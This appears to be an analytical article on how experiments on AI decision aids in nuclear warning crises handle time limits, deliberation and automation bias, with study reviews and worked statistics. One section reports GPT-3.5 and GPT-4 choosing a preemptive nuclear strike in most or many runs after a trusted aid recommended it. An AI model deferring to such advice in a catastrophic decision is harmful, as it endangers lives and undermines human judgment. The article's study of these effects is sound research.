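# How experiments on AI-aided crisis decisions measure deliberation time and time pressure

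## What decision time means in a nuclear warning crisis

A nuclear warning crisis begins when sensors indicate that nuclear missiles may be heading for a country, and its leader has to choose a response before the evidence is complete. In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and a missile from Russia would arrive in about half an hour. Military planners want artificial intelligence (AI) to help process the warning data. Some expect faster assessment to give the president more time to think, while critics expect it to push leaders into deciding sooner.

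The dispute concerns AI decision aids, which are software that gives a person an assessment or recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Because nobody can test such an aid on a president facing a real alarm, researchers have studied people in simulated crises and in more ordinary tasks with machine advice. How much anyone can learn from the results depends a good deal on how each experimenter limited or measured decision time.

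### Launch on warning

Most of the time pressure comes from the option to launch on warning, which officials often call "launch under attack". This means firing one's own missiles after sensors report an attack but before the attacking warheads land. The idea dates from the late 1950s. According to documents at the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, the White House science adviser Jerome Wiesner pointed out in 1959 that sensors that could detect a Soviet launch might give the United States time to fire its missiles before it lost them. The first warning radars gave about fifteen minutes' notice.

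From early on, officials argued about whether to fire on warning. A second collection, from the National Security Archive (2019), includes a 1968 Strategic Air Command history that favoured firing on warning as the best military response to Soviet submarine missiles. It also includes a critique by a Carter administration official, who accepted that a president could decide within a few minutes but argued that policy should not require him to.

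Time pressure applies mainly to the decision to launch missiles in silos. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, points out that submarines on patrol are very hard to find and that bombers can move to other bases if warning comes early enough. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in silos can neither hide nor move. Successive administrations have kept the option of launching them on warning while adopting a policy of not relying on it. The deadline therefore applies only to that option. A president who lets it pass may lose the silo missiles but still has the submarines, and Chambers and colleagues insist that the president can take as long as needed and can always gather more information. The option looks likely to stay, though. In written answers to senators in October 2025 (*Advance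 Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*), Correll, the nominee to head US Strategic Command, opposed any reduction in the alert level of the ICBM force.

### From detection to order

Bruce Blair, a former launch control officer and later a nuclear disarmament specialist at Princeton, reconstructed the sequence minute by minute. The table condenses his timeline for an incoming Russian missile from *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019).

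| Minutes after Russian launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | A US infrared satellite detects the missile's hot plume |
| 4 | Early-warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in a threat |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and dial in advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options, and recommends one |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates; up to minute 15, ground radars detect the missiles and teams confirm the attack |
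| 17–22 | The president gives the order and proves his or her identity; the Pentagon transmits it; crews authenticate it and prepare |
| 22–27 | US ICBMs leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to detonate |

This sequence includes several checks against false alarms. Chambers and colleagues describe how human analysts interpret the data and weigh them against the international situation. A threat must also appear in two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. A conference then combines the information from the various sources. In Blair's reconstruction, the radar confirmation arrives only after the president's briefing, so assessment continues into the time for deciding.

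The president would join an emergency conference with the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military advisers, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). They advise the president, who alone makes the decision. Blair adds that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the call in time, both in exercises and in real situations, and that those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views.

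Estimates of how many minutes a president would have to decide vary widely. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three at best. Annie Jacobsen's book, as cited in New Politics, gives six. Blair's table gives seven, though The Japan Times (2017) had earlier reported his upper limit as ten, and an issue brief from the Nuclear Threat Initiative gives "at most twelve". Writers measure the decision period between different points and allow different amounts of time for the steps before and after it. Lewis, for example, subtracts the time needed to rule out a false alarm and to launch the ICBMs. The figures are based on reconstructed procedure, and it is hard to see what else they could be based on, since, according to Chambers and colleagues, staff caught every past false missile warning before it reached a presidential decision on nuclear use.

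### Available time, time used and deliberation

"Decision time" can mean at least four things, and much of the argument about AI slides between them.

Available time runs from when a decision-maker receives an assessment to the last moment a decision can take effect. Time used is the part of that period that passes before the decision-maker decides. Deliberation is checking evidence, comparing options and consulting others during that time. Some of the time used may pass without deliberation, as when a president waits on a bad telephone line. Time pressure is the strain of having, or believing one has, less time than the task requires.

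Available time follows from simple bookkeeping:

**available time = total warning time − assessment time − communication time**

Total warning time runs from first detection until the option disappears. Communication time is the time needed to notify and brief the leader, then to send and carry out the order. By Blair's figures, detection comes at minute 1 and the first detonations at minute 27, so total warning time is 26 minutes. The first assessment takes 3 minutes, notification and briefing take 6, and everything from the order to the last ICBM leaving its silo takes 10. That leaves 26 − 3 − (6 + 10) = 7 minutes for the decision.

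If an aid performed that first assessment instantly, the president would gain three minutes. Any larger gain would have to come from faster notification and briefing, or from earlier warning. This calculation is based on the steps happening one after another, but in Blair's account, radar operators are still confirming the attack while the president thinks.

In an example with invented numbers, total warning time is 20 minutes and communication takes 10. Human analysts need 4 minutes for their assessment, so the leader has 20 − 4 − 10 = 6 minutes and spends 5 of them questioning the evidence and talking to advisers. With an AI decision aid, assessment takes only 1 minute, and the available time rises to 20 − 1 − 10 = 9 minutes. But the leader finds the AI's assessment convincing, accepts it, and decides after 2 minutes.

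The window has grown from 6 minutes to 9, but the leader now uses only 2 minutes, down from 5, and leaves 7 unused instead of 1. Deliberation can't last longer than the time used, so its maximum length has also fallen from 5 minutes to 2. A different leader might have spent 8 of the 9 minutes on hard questions, and these figures don't show which of the two a real leader would resemble.

People further down the chain may also have used some of the minutes cut from assessment to deliberate. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported five American missiles. Petrov thought an attack with only five missiles unlikely and knew the system was new. Sunlight on clouds had caused the alarm, and the doubts he weighed during assessment kept him from reporting it as an attack.

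Time pressure can differ even when the available time is the same, because it depends partly on belief. Chambers and colleagues define a constrained time window as a situation in which the United States "may perceive" a chance to achieve certain objectives with nuclear weapons before its position worsens or a course of action is lost. Two presidents with the same seven minutes could feel very different pressure if only one feared that the communications network was about to fail. The same study lists bad assumptions, groupthink and information overload as separate routes to miscalculation. It treats relief from time pressure as a means to better decisions, so the value of extra minutes depends on how they are used.

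### The case for lengthening and the case for compression

Military commanders make the most confident claims that AI will lengthen the window. *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI could give leaders more "decision space". In his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton* (2025), he credited the modernisation of nuclear command systems as a whole with expanding "Presidential decision space" and said that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Expanding decision space increases the time available, whereas accelerating a decision reduces the time used. A command could do both at once, as in the invented example above.

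Outside the military, Messmer, who writes for Chatham House, argues that using AI in early warning could give leaders more time to decide and to de-escalate, because a model can recognise patterns faster and analyse data more comprehensively than a person. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, argues that AI could improve how warning systems process, verify and present information. Both arguments mainly concern the assessment term. Correll, by then Cotton's successor, instead argues, in remarks covered by GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, that AI can flag signs of change long before a human analyst would spot them. That would add to total warning time, possibly by far more than three minutes if the signs appeared hours or days before a launch.

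The case for compression has several strands, and the people who hold them do not always agree with one another.

The first is deference, since people may accept the machine's assessment and stop looking. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to rely on an automated aid more than its reliability warrants. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, fear that this bias is most likely when a person is short of time and under heavy mental load. Messmer partly shares this worry despite her hopes for early warning, because operators may have too little time or information to challenge a wrong output.

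Checking procedures can also absorb the time that AI saves. Amoroso and colleagues call the hope of extra minutes an illusion. They argue that a leader cannot tell from a system's high accuracy in testing whether a particular alarm is one of the rare false ones. Machine-learning systems also make errors that a person looking at the same data would not make, and their reasoning is hard to inspect. With nuclear war at stake, someone has to check the alarm, and this may take as much time as the system saved, or more. This is a serious objection to counting the saved minutes as free time, but a weaker one to the claim that AI could increase deliberation, since checking evidence is a form of deliberation. The checking would, however, leave less time to compare options and consult advisers.

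Organisations can also use up the time AI saves by expecting people to work faster. Amoroso and colleagues cite reporting by +972 Magazine and Local Call on Israeli targeting in Gaza, in which anonymous sources described a rise from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. One source said they gave each target about 20 seconds before authorising a strike. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish this induced scarcity of time, which comes from superiors' expectations, from the inherent scarcity that missile flight imposes. The Gaza accounts are unconfirmed and concern a stream of conventional strikes, so they apply only loosely to a single decision by a president, but they do show how faster machines could leave the person deciding with no extra time.

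Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current AI systems could speed up escalation spirals and overwhelm decision-makers with information. If both sides move faster, total warning time falls, and quicker assessment may only make up for the lost time. Apart from AI, Chambers and colleagues expected advanced cruise missiles and fast manoeuvring vehicles to reduce the time for choosing a response. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (June 2026) raises a more serious version of Correll's warning, the possibility that systems built to predict a launch will encourage strikes before any launch occurs.

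The two camps could mostly agree on how to count decision time. They disagree about what leaders, staffs and adversaries would do with a faster assessment. Experiments can test leaders' responses most directly and staffs' responses to some extent, but they largely can't test whether an arms race in speed would follow.

### Four ways a study can treat time

In a study with no clock, participants read a scenario, see the machine's advice and answer whenever they like, even if the scenario describes an emergency. Such a study can show whether people accept a machine's assessment, which is relevant to deference, but it does not estimate any term of the identity or the time used.

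A fixed time limit, which researchers also call forced pacing, is one that the experimenter sets but does not vary independently of other conditions. For example, all participants might get ten minutes, or a shorter limit might always come with a harder task. Researchers then know how much time participants had and how they behaved within it, but not whether they would have behaved differently with more time.

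In experiments that vary the time limit, some participants get a shorter limit or a visible countdown and others do not, while the rest of the task stays the same. Researchers can then estimate how available time affects choices, errors and reliance on the aid. The results bear directly on the claim that extra minutes would help, but they don't show whether an aid would produce those minutes in a real command system. Evidence about assessment and communication time has to come from exercises or tests of the systems, as reported speed gains in military staff work do.

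Recorded response time measures the time a person uses between the appearance of a question or piece of advice and their answer. If participants with an aid answer faster than those without one, the second half of the invented example has some support. But a short response time is ambiguous, because a person may answer quickly after understanding the evidence or without looking at it.

Experimenters can combine these treatments, for instance by recording response times under two different time limits. They also have to choose when the advice appears. Participants in an advice-first design see it before making any judgement, while those in an answer-first design commit to an answer, then see the advice and may revise. Blair's sequence is closer to advice-first, since the president hears an assessment and a recommendation before offering any view. An answer-first design may understate deference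 to the advice because it has participants think unaided first, which the real sequence does not guarantee.

Its advantage is that it shows when participants switch, meaning they change their first answer after seeing the advice. Switching doesn't prove automation bias, because it is sensible to move towards the answer of a machine that has better information. A more telling measure is the over-reliance rate, which is how often participants give the machine's answer when its advice is wrong or inferior. To calculate it, experimenters have to include cases in which they know the machine is wrong.

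## Survey experiments that set no clock

In a survey experiment, researchers write two or more versions of a short scenario, assign them to respondents at random and compare the answers. Respondents usually have no time limit. Researchers can use this method to reach legislators and officials who might not have a day to spare for a war game, and to test fairly cleanly whether changing one detail of a crisis changes what people choose.

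### AI as the analyst and AI as the threat

Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence*, ran two such experiments on US national security experts. The experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. They also thought retaliation was more justified when a rival's AI-enabled weapon killed American troops by accident than when the accident involved only human operators.

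The first result is evidence against the idea that experts accept whatever a machine tells them, since AI analysis moved them to action less readily than human analysis did. But they could have arrived at their reluctance in very different ways. One expert might dismiss the AI's analysis in seconds, while another spends a long time looking for reasons to believe it and finds none, and both would give the same answer in the survey. The abstract doesn't mention a deadline in the scenarios, a time limit or response times. Abstracts seldom include such detail, so the omission is weak evidence about the procedure, but the main findings are about what the experts chose, not how long they took.

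Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, asked whether an adversary's nuclear threat works better when AI would carry it out. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia invades Estonia and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin keeps the final decision. In the other, Russian AI systems launch automatically if early-warning sensors detect the NATO action. Respondents estimated the chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crossed this line, and said whether they would support the United Kingdom in crossing it.

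Among 800 members of the British public in September 2023, automating the threat raised the estimated chance of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points and the share who strongly opposed crossing the line from 10.9% to 20%. A second public sample, of about 1,060 people, read milder wording that no longer gave a computer the final decision. They still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in their support for crossing the line was not statistically significant. The 117 Members of Parliament (MPs) who answered in October 2024 put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both versions, yet were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been more cautious because they felt less sure of their estimate for an unfamiliar system, or may have thought backing down would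 be easier to justify to voters.

The AI in this scenario advises nobody, so the study can't show how leaders would treat a machine's assessment. It is even less informative about decision time. The article calls the situation a "time-critical crisis", and the preprint of the same study, *Out of the Loop* (2025), mentions the hope that better early warning would give leaders more time to consider a response, but none of the versions varies time. The only urgency in the quoted scenario is that Russia would launch "immediately" after NATO crossed the line, which doesn't limit how long an MP could deliberate before crossing it. The article mentions no time limit for answering and doesn't report how long respondents took.

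### Deadlines in the story and clocks on the screen

A researcher could add a deadline to a scenario like this one, for instance by writing that the prime minister has ten minutes to decide, but that would not limit the respondent's own time. One respondent could answer in fifteen seconds, and another could reread the text and answer half an hour later. A countdown on the screen does limit respondents, because once it runs out they can no longer check the evidence or change their answer.

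A deadline stated in the scenario may still affect answers, since a respondent who imagines the scene vividly may feel some time pressure. Respondents may also reason about the deadline, concluding that an option will soon disappear or that the prime minister has no time to call an ally. Their answers show what they think a leader with ten minutes ought to do, but not whether they could do it themselves in that time, and people may well overrate how carefully they would think. An experiment could set the story's deadline at ten minutes for some respondents and two days for others, which would reveal something about how people judge urgency. To learn how people behave when time is short, the experimenter has to limit the time they actually have, as in aircraft-identification and simulated early-warning tasks.

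Total completion time is a poor measure of deliberation time or time pressure. Survey platforms often log how long a respondent took from the first page to the last, but that total includes interruptions and the time spent reading instructions and answering background questions. Two people could both finish in ten minutes even if one read for eight minutes and made the crucial choice in five seconds, while the other skimmed the scenario in one minute and thought about the choice for four.

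Comparing average total times between groups doesn't solve the problem, because the versions may differ in length. In the first public study by Schwartz and Horowitz, the passage describing the automated threat is about 80 words long, compared with 30 for the one that leaves Putin in charge. At an ordinary reading speed of around 240 words a minute, the longer passage takes about twelve seconds longer to read, so the automated group would look slower even if its members deliberated no longer than the others. Totals for the MPs would be even harder to interpret because, according to the preprint, each MP answered the questions after an ambiguous threat and then again after each of the two nuclear threats.

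### Nuclear surveys without AI

Nuclear weapons surveys unrelated to AI also set no clock. In *Atomic responsiveness*, Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025) asked 103 British parliamentarians, 420 US government employees and 406 British ones to imagine themselves as their country's national security adviser. The respondents read fictional classified memos and said how likely they were to recommend a nuclear strike. In one memo, Iran had attacked American or British bases with chemical weapons. Some respondents read that 81% of the public supported nuclear retaliation, and others that 81% opposed it. Public support raised the share likely to recommend a nuclear strike from 34% to 57% among the US government employees, from 26% to 42% among the British ones and from 19% to 35% among the parliamentarians.

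The effect was weaker in a second scenario, in which North Korea had already used nuclear weapons. Only the British officials' recommendations showed a statistically significant change there. In both cases, the attack is over by the time the memo arrives with casualty estimates. Since no missiles are in flight, the scenario doesn't need a deadline of minutes, and the article describes neither a deadline in the scenario nor a time limit for respondents.

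*When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, a 2026 article in the Texas National Security Review, comes closer to a claim about pace. Its 2,957 American respondents chose between continuing a ground war against Iran and ending it with a nuclear strike. Support for a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians was 13.8% when the scenario gave no figure for American deaths and 50% when it projected 40,000. The researchers then offered everyone a choice of two bombs. Among people who had first seen only a bomb that would kill 2 million, overall support for a nuclear strike rose from 27.6% to 40.0% once the smaller bomb was also an option.

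The article labels these two choices "Time 1" and "Time 2", but the labels refer only to their order in the survey. The instructions told respondents to read carefully, and the description of the procedure mentions no time limit. Yet the article says the finding has significant implications for leaders who receive several options "under severe time pressures". That may be true, but people in a hurry might rely more on a quick comparison between two bombs, or they might choose the first option without comparing. The experiment can't show which is more likely because respondents could take as long as they wanted.

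| Study | Respondents | What differed between versions | Deadline in the scenario | Limit on the screen | Answer times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (abstract) | US national security experts | AI or human analysis; an accident with or without AI | None mentioned | None mentioned | None given |
| Schwartz and Horowitz | 117 MPs; 800 and about 1,060 members of the UK public | Automated or human-controlled threat | None in the quoted text | None mentioned | None given |
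| Smetana and colleagues | 103 UK parliamentarians; 826 US and UK officials | Public support for a nuclear strike | None described | None mentioned | None given |
| *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* | 2,957 US adults | Expected American and Iranian deaths | None described | None mentioned | None given |

These two surveys suggest that the lack of a time limit comes from the survey method and has little to do with AI as a subject. But they are a small part of the field: Smetana and colleagues count about ninety academic articles on the non-use of nuclear weapons in the past decade, more than 40% of which relied mainly on surveys.

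### How far the defence of clockless designs holds

Researchers have practical reasons to leave out a clock, especially when they survey elites, who are hard to find. A 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, had 111 respondents (*What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). Schwartz and Horowitz showed every MP both nuclear threats to get more statistical power from a small sample, and they dropped some outcome questions because the polling firm YouGov limited how many they could ask.

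The parliamentarians in the Iran scenario show how little room such a sample leaves. The 16-point effect of public support was clearly significant among British officials. An effect of the same size among the 103 parliamentarians just missed the usual threshold (p = .054). A rough calculation from the percentages shows why. With about 51 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is

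**√(0.19 × 0.81 / 51 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 51) ≈ 0.086**

or 8.6 percentage points. A difference has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant, which here means about 17 points.

If half of each group had also answered against a countdown, the researchers could still have compared high with low public support across all 103 people with about the same precision. The result would have been an average over hurried and unhurried respondents. They could also have compared everyone who had a countdown with everyone who did not. But they would have had very little chance of learning whether the countdown changed the effect of public opinion. That test compares four groups of about 26 and has twice the standard error, so the countdown would have had to shift the 16-point effect by about 34 points to be detectable.

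In a study of AI, the equivalent comparison is whether people treat a machine's assessment differently when they are short of time. This evidence is the most needed in the debate over nuclear warning, but the scarcity of MPs as participants is a good reason not to seek it with a hundred of them.

A shortage of respondents is a much weaker reason for leaving out a clock when the sample comes from the public. By the same arithmetic, the second public sample in Schwartz and Horowitz was large enough to detect whether a countdown changed the effect of automation by about 12 points. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* varied the numbers of dead across fourteen versions of its survey, with roughly 200 people in each. That was a reasonable choice for a study of how people weigh lives, but the sample was large enough to test a clock too. Smetana and colleagues also found more than 800 officials through an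 online recruitment platform, so people with government experience are not always as scarce as MPs. Recording how long each page stayed open wouldn't have required any extra groups or questions.

One reason to test the countdown on the public is that leaders may react the same way. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a meta-analysis by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer of 162 paired experiments, in which the effects on elites and on the public had the same direction more than 98% of the time. Their own results are a reason not to rely on this too much, since both public samples found the automated threat more credible and the MPs did not. These studies don't show whether political experience makes people steadier under time pressure.

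Researchers can also reply that they set out to measure attitudes, which is a complete answer for many of their questions. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* describes a survey in which 96% of respondents agreed that humans rather than AI should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Readers can interpret that result without knowing how long respondents took to answer. The same is true of much of the work by Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg. Lin-Greenberg's summary of a talk on the subject, the Cato Institute's *Perceptions of AI and Crisis Decision Making*, presents the research as a study of how officials' perceptions of AI affect their decisions on the use of force. Their experiments can show that such perceptions matter, however long respondents took.

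The defence fails when someone uses the results to say how fast leaders would decide, or what they would do with extra minutes. It also fails, less obviously, when someone assumes that an attitude measured without a time limit will hold when people are rushed. The caution that Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg found doesn't rule out the automation bias that Amoroso and colleagues expect under time pressure. Experts who distrust an AI's analysis when they can think it over might still accept it with four minutes left, or they might distrust it even more. To find out, researchers would have to give similar experts the same analysis under a short time limit and a long one.

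## Experiments with fixed time limits

A few experiments on military decisions gave participants an actual time limit. They mainly studied trust in machines and used the limit to make the task harder. None of them varied the limit while keeping everything else the same.

### A false alarm and 105 seconds

The experiment that most closely resembles a nuclear warning is in Tao Burga's undergraduate thesis, *AI-nuclear integration*. It put 113 people in roughly the position of Petrov, the Soviet officer who doubted his warning system in 1983. They worked through five invented crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 early-warning indicators. These ranged from "no abnormalities" to a sudden near-silence in communications that might mean preparations for an attack. Participants estimated the chance of a North Korean launch and decided whether to launch a preemptive nuclear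 strike. They had one minute and 45 seconds for each scenario.

A control group saw only the indicators. Two other groups also saw a risk assessment, which they believed came from a language model trained on military data, though Burga had fixed its content in advance. The first four scenarios were training, and after each one participants learned whether North Korea had launched. The assessment was roughly right all four times for one group, but for the other it was wrong once, giving an unreasonably high risk for a calm situation. In the fifth scenario the indicators again looked fairly calm, but the assessment put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended striking first.

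Among people whose aid had been reliable so far, 31.4% launched, compared with 8.8% of the control group, which had no aid, and 9.1% of the group that had seen the aid fail. Burga's summary doesn't give the group sizes, but if everyone's answer counted, only one split of 113 people fits all three percentages: 11 launches among 35 people, 3 among 34 and 4 among 44. The gap of 22.6 percentage points between a reliable aid and no aid is therefore based on very few people. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 41 points, so the effect is probably real but could be modest or very large.

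Because every group had the same 105 seconds, a difference in limits can't explain why one group launched more than three times as often as the others. That makes the design a fair test of what Burga wanted to study, which was automation bias. The trouble starts when someone asks whether a longer limit would have changed the rates. If L stands for the launch rate, the experiment measured this gap:

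**L(reliable aid, 105 seconds) − L(no aid, 105 seconds) = 22.6 points**

To find out whether haste made people more deferential, Burga would have needed the same gap at a longer limit, say ten minutes:

**effect of extra time on the gap = [L(reliable aid, 10 minutes) − L(no aid, 10 minutes)] − 22.6 points**

Nobody in the experiment had ten minutes, so both terms in the bracket are unknown. The table gives three sets of invented figures for them, all compatible with Burga's results.

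| Launch rate with no aid, 10 minutes | Launch rate with reliable aid, 10 minutes | Gap | Effect of the extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 9% | 0 points | Removes the deference |
| 9% | 31% | 22 points | Almost none |
| 3% | 40% | 37 points | Increases the deference |

In the first case, people followed the aid because they didn't have time to get through the indicators, and with ten minutes they would have noticed that the evidence didn't support its advice. In the second, they trusted the machine because it had been right four times out of four, and more time would not have changed their minds. In the third, people without an aid might use the extra minutes to conclude that all is calm, while people with one might look for signs that the machine is right and find some among the indicators.

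The first case has some merit. Participants had 105 seconds to read 25 indicators and enter two answers, which left at most about four seconds per indicator. The groups with an aid also had to read its assessment, so if anything they had less time than the control group, which may explain part of the 22.6 points.

But the group that had seen the aid fail had as much to read and as little time, and it launched about as rarely as the control group. The tight limit did not make people follow an aid they had reason to doubt, which suggests that trust mattered more than haste. Trust and time pressure could still work together, since people who trust an aid may check it only when they have time to spare.

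Burga also gave the survey to two of OpenAI's language models, ten times per condition. With the reliable aid, launches in the fifth scenario rose from 0% to 90% for GPT-3.5 and from 0% to 40% for GPT-4. A countdown doesn't put a language model under time pressure, so haste can't have produced this pattern. These results support few conclusions about people, but they do show that a tendency to follow the aid can arise without time pressure.

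Burga's summary reports launch rates and risk estimates but no response times, which would help show whether the time limit stopped people from checking. If most people had answered after 50 seconds, the limit did not stop them, and more time alone would probably have changed little. The limit would be a much more plausible explanation if they were still reading when the time ran out.

Burga lists time pressure among the reasons to expect more automation bias in a real crisis than in the experiment. The amount of time alone doesn't clearly support this, because the seven minutes in Blair's reconstruction are four times as long as these participants had. But a president would also face far more complicated evidence and have to take part in a telephone conference. Burga also says bias could be lower in a real crisis, because people may make more effort when the stakes are real.

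The sample limits how far the results apply to presidents. About 68% of participants reported no significant relevant expertise, and only 7% knew much about nuclear security. In addition, no group received the same warning from a human analyst, so the result may reflect deference to any adviser with a good record.

The obvious extension, a second batch of 113 people with a ten-minute limit, would have been a weak test. Even if the extra time had completely removed the effect of the aid, the change would have been statistically significant in only about half of such experiments.

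### Ten seconds, then seven

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia, Japan and Sweden. Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's by comparing its features with a guide. Horowitz and Kahn chose this task partly because fairly junior personnel do such work, and the general public is a more reasonable stand-in for them than for a president.

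Respondents began with five practice rounds that had no time limit and gave feedback after each answer. On average they got 2.65 out of 5 right, barely better than guessing, so many of them had little reason to trust their own judgment when the timed rounds began.

In the ten real rounds, respondents first had either 10 or 7 seconds to identify the aircraft. Then a "team member", described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, offered a recommendation. The team member was also described as having either "extensive testing and training" or training that was still under way. The recommendation was randomly right or wrong, and respondents could keep their first answer or change it. In about one round in nine, respondents received no recommendation and their first answer stood.

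People switched their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. If advice is randomly correct half the time, it will contradict the first answer in about half the rounds, regardless of the respondent's skill. If hardly anyone switched after the adviser agreed with them, respondents switched in roughly 45% of the rounds where it disagreed.

The main finding is that switching rates varied with people's background in AI. Among those who received AI advice, the predicted switching rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most.

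Horowitz and Kahn describe the 10 and 7 seconds as limits on identifying the aircraft. They mention no limit on the decision to switch answers in either the article or its appendix. A sample screen from a later replication shows the recommendation, a reminder of the respondent's first answer and two options for the final one, but no time limit. As far as the published materials show, people had to identify the aircraft quickly but could take as long as they wanted to consider the advice.

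The main fear about nuclear warning is that a president would have too little time to judge the assessment itself. Someone who has only glimpsed an aircraft may welcome advice because they are unsure of their own answer, while someone who has seconds to judge the advice may accept it because they have no time to find a flaw. Both would look like deference, but the time limits in this experiment could produce only the first kind.

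### Time, visibility and order

Horowitz and Kahn estimate that respondents were 3.4 percentage points more likely to switch in the harder rounds, with a standard error of 0.3 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. With AI advice, difficulty had about twice as large an effect as describing the algorithm as well tested. The effect of difficulty is not necessarily the effect of time pressure.

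The harder rounds differed from the easier ones in at least two other ways, however. They always came second, as rounds six to ten, and the image hid some of the aircraft's features completely instead of partly. As for the limit, Horowitz and Kahn name the 10 or 7 seconds and the partial or complete obscuring together as what made a round easier or harder. The natural reading is that the harder rounds had the 7-second limit, although they don't spell it out. On that reading, and leaving aside any extra effect of the changes in combination, the estimate is a sum:

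**0.034 = T + V + O**

Here T is the effect of cutting the limit from 10 to 7 seconds, V is the effect of hiding a feature completely, and O is the effect of coming later in the survey. The order could work in either direction. People may have become better at recognising aircraft and so needed less help, or they may have grown tired and accepted more of it. With one equation and three unknowns, very different values fit equally well, as these invented ones do:

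| T (less time) | V (hidden feature) | O (later round) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.034 | 0 | 0 | 0.034 |
| 0 | 0.034 | 0 | 0.034 |
| −0.010 | 0.060 | −0.016 | 0.034 |

As the third row shows, the estimate doesn't establish whether less time makes people switch more or less. Visibility seems the most likely main cause. A respondent who can't see the tail has good reason to listen to someone who claims to know what it looks like, and would not see it with three more seconds.

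Two additional kinds of round would have been enough to separate the effects:

| Round | Limit | Features | Position | Part of the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 seconds | Partly obscured | First half | Yes |
| B | 7 seconds | Partly obscured | First half | No |
| C | 7 seconds | Completely obscured | First half | No |
| D | 7 seconds | Completely obscured | Second half | Yes |

Each step down the table changes one thing. T is the difference in switching between B and A, V is the difference between C and B, and O is the difference between D and C. These add up to the total difference between D and A, which Horowitz and Kahn estimated. The scheme's weakness is that it measures the effect of time only for partly obscured aircraft, and people might react differently to a short limit when they can see less.

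A better design would combine both limits with both levels of visibility to make four kinds of round, and shuffle them for each respondent. Shuffling would spread any effect of practice or fatigue evenly over the four kinds. Researchers could then compare all the 7-second rounds with all the 10-second ones, and also check whether the shorter limit mattered more when the image was poor. They would need no extra respondents, because all of the roughly 90,000 rounds would still count towards the comparison of limits. A drone-operator study with limits of 15 and 4 seconds shows that varying the limit in a military task is practical.

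Even then, a rise in switching under a short limit would not alone show automation bias, since people in a hurry may lean on any adviser. In the published estimates, the harder rounds raised switching by 3.5 points when the advice came from an AI and by 4.1 points when it came from a human analyst, a difference within the margin of error. (Both exceed the overall estimate of 3.4 because that estimate includes some 10,000 rounds without advice, in which nobody could switch.) This suggests that haste, poor visibility and fatigue, in whatever mixture, did not make people favor the AI's advice over the analyst's.

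Horowitz and Kahn did not set out to measure the effect of time. They expected time constraints to make automation bias more likely, but they offered no hypothesis about it because they regarded the relationship as well established by earlier research. This was a sensible choice for a study of how people's background in AI shapes their reliance on it, since the time limit and the obscured images only had to make people unsure enough for advice to matter. But whether time constraints increase automation bias is disputed in the case of nuclear warning. Horowitz and Kahn assumed that they do, so the 0.034 can't count as new evidence for it.

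### The West Point replication

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey aged 25 or under who had attended university.

The test for automation bias uses only the five easier rounds, in which a careful respondent could check the aid's answer against the guide. This is reasonable, because accepting advice that one can't check is not obviously a bias. It also avoids confusing the effects of time and visibility. But if the easier rounds all had the 10-second limit, everyone in the test had the same amount of time, so the data can't show whether time made any difference.

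In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the machine's recommendation 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. These rates appear to include rounds in which the machine was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, Kahn and colleagues' statistical model predicts 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. These predictions are closer to an over-reliance rate, although they still leave out people who had already chosen the wrong answer before the machine recommended it.

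The paper gives two sets of figures for how often participants switched overall. In its summary tables, cadets switched in 14% of rounds with advice and civilians in 23%. In the text, the rates are 6.5% and 11.6%, about half as large, and Kahn and colleagues don't explain the difference. Cadets switched roughly 60% as often as civilians in both sets, but an estimate of how often people give way to advice could be wrong by a factor of about two.

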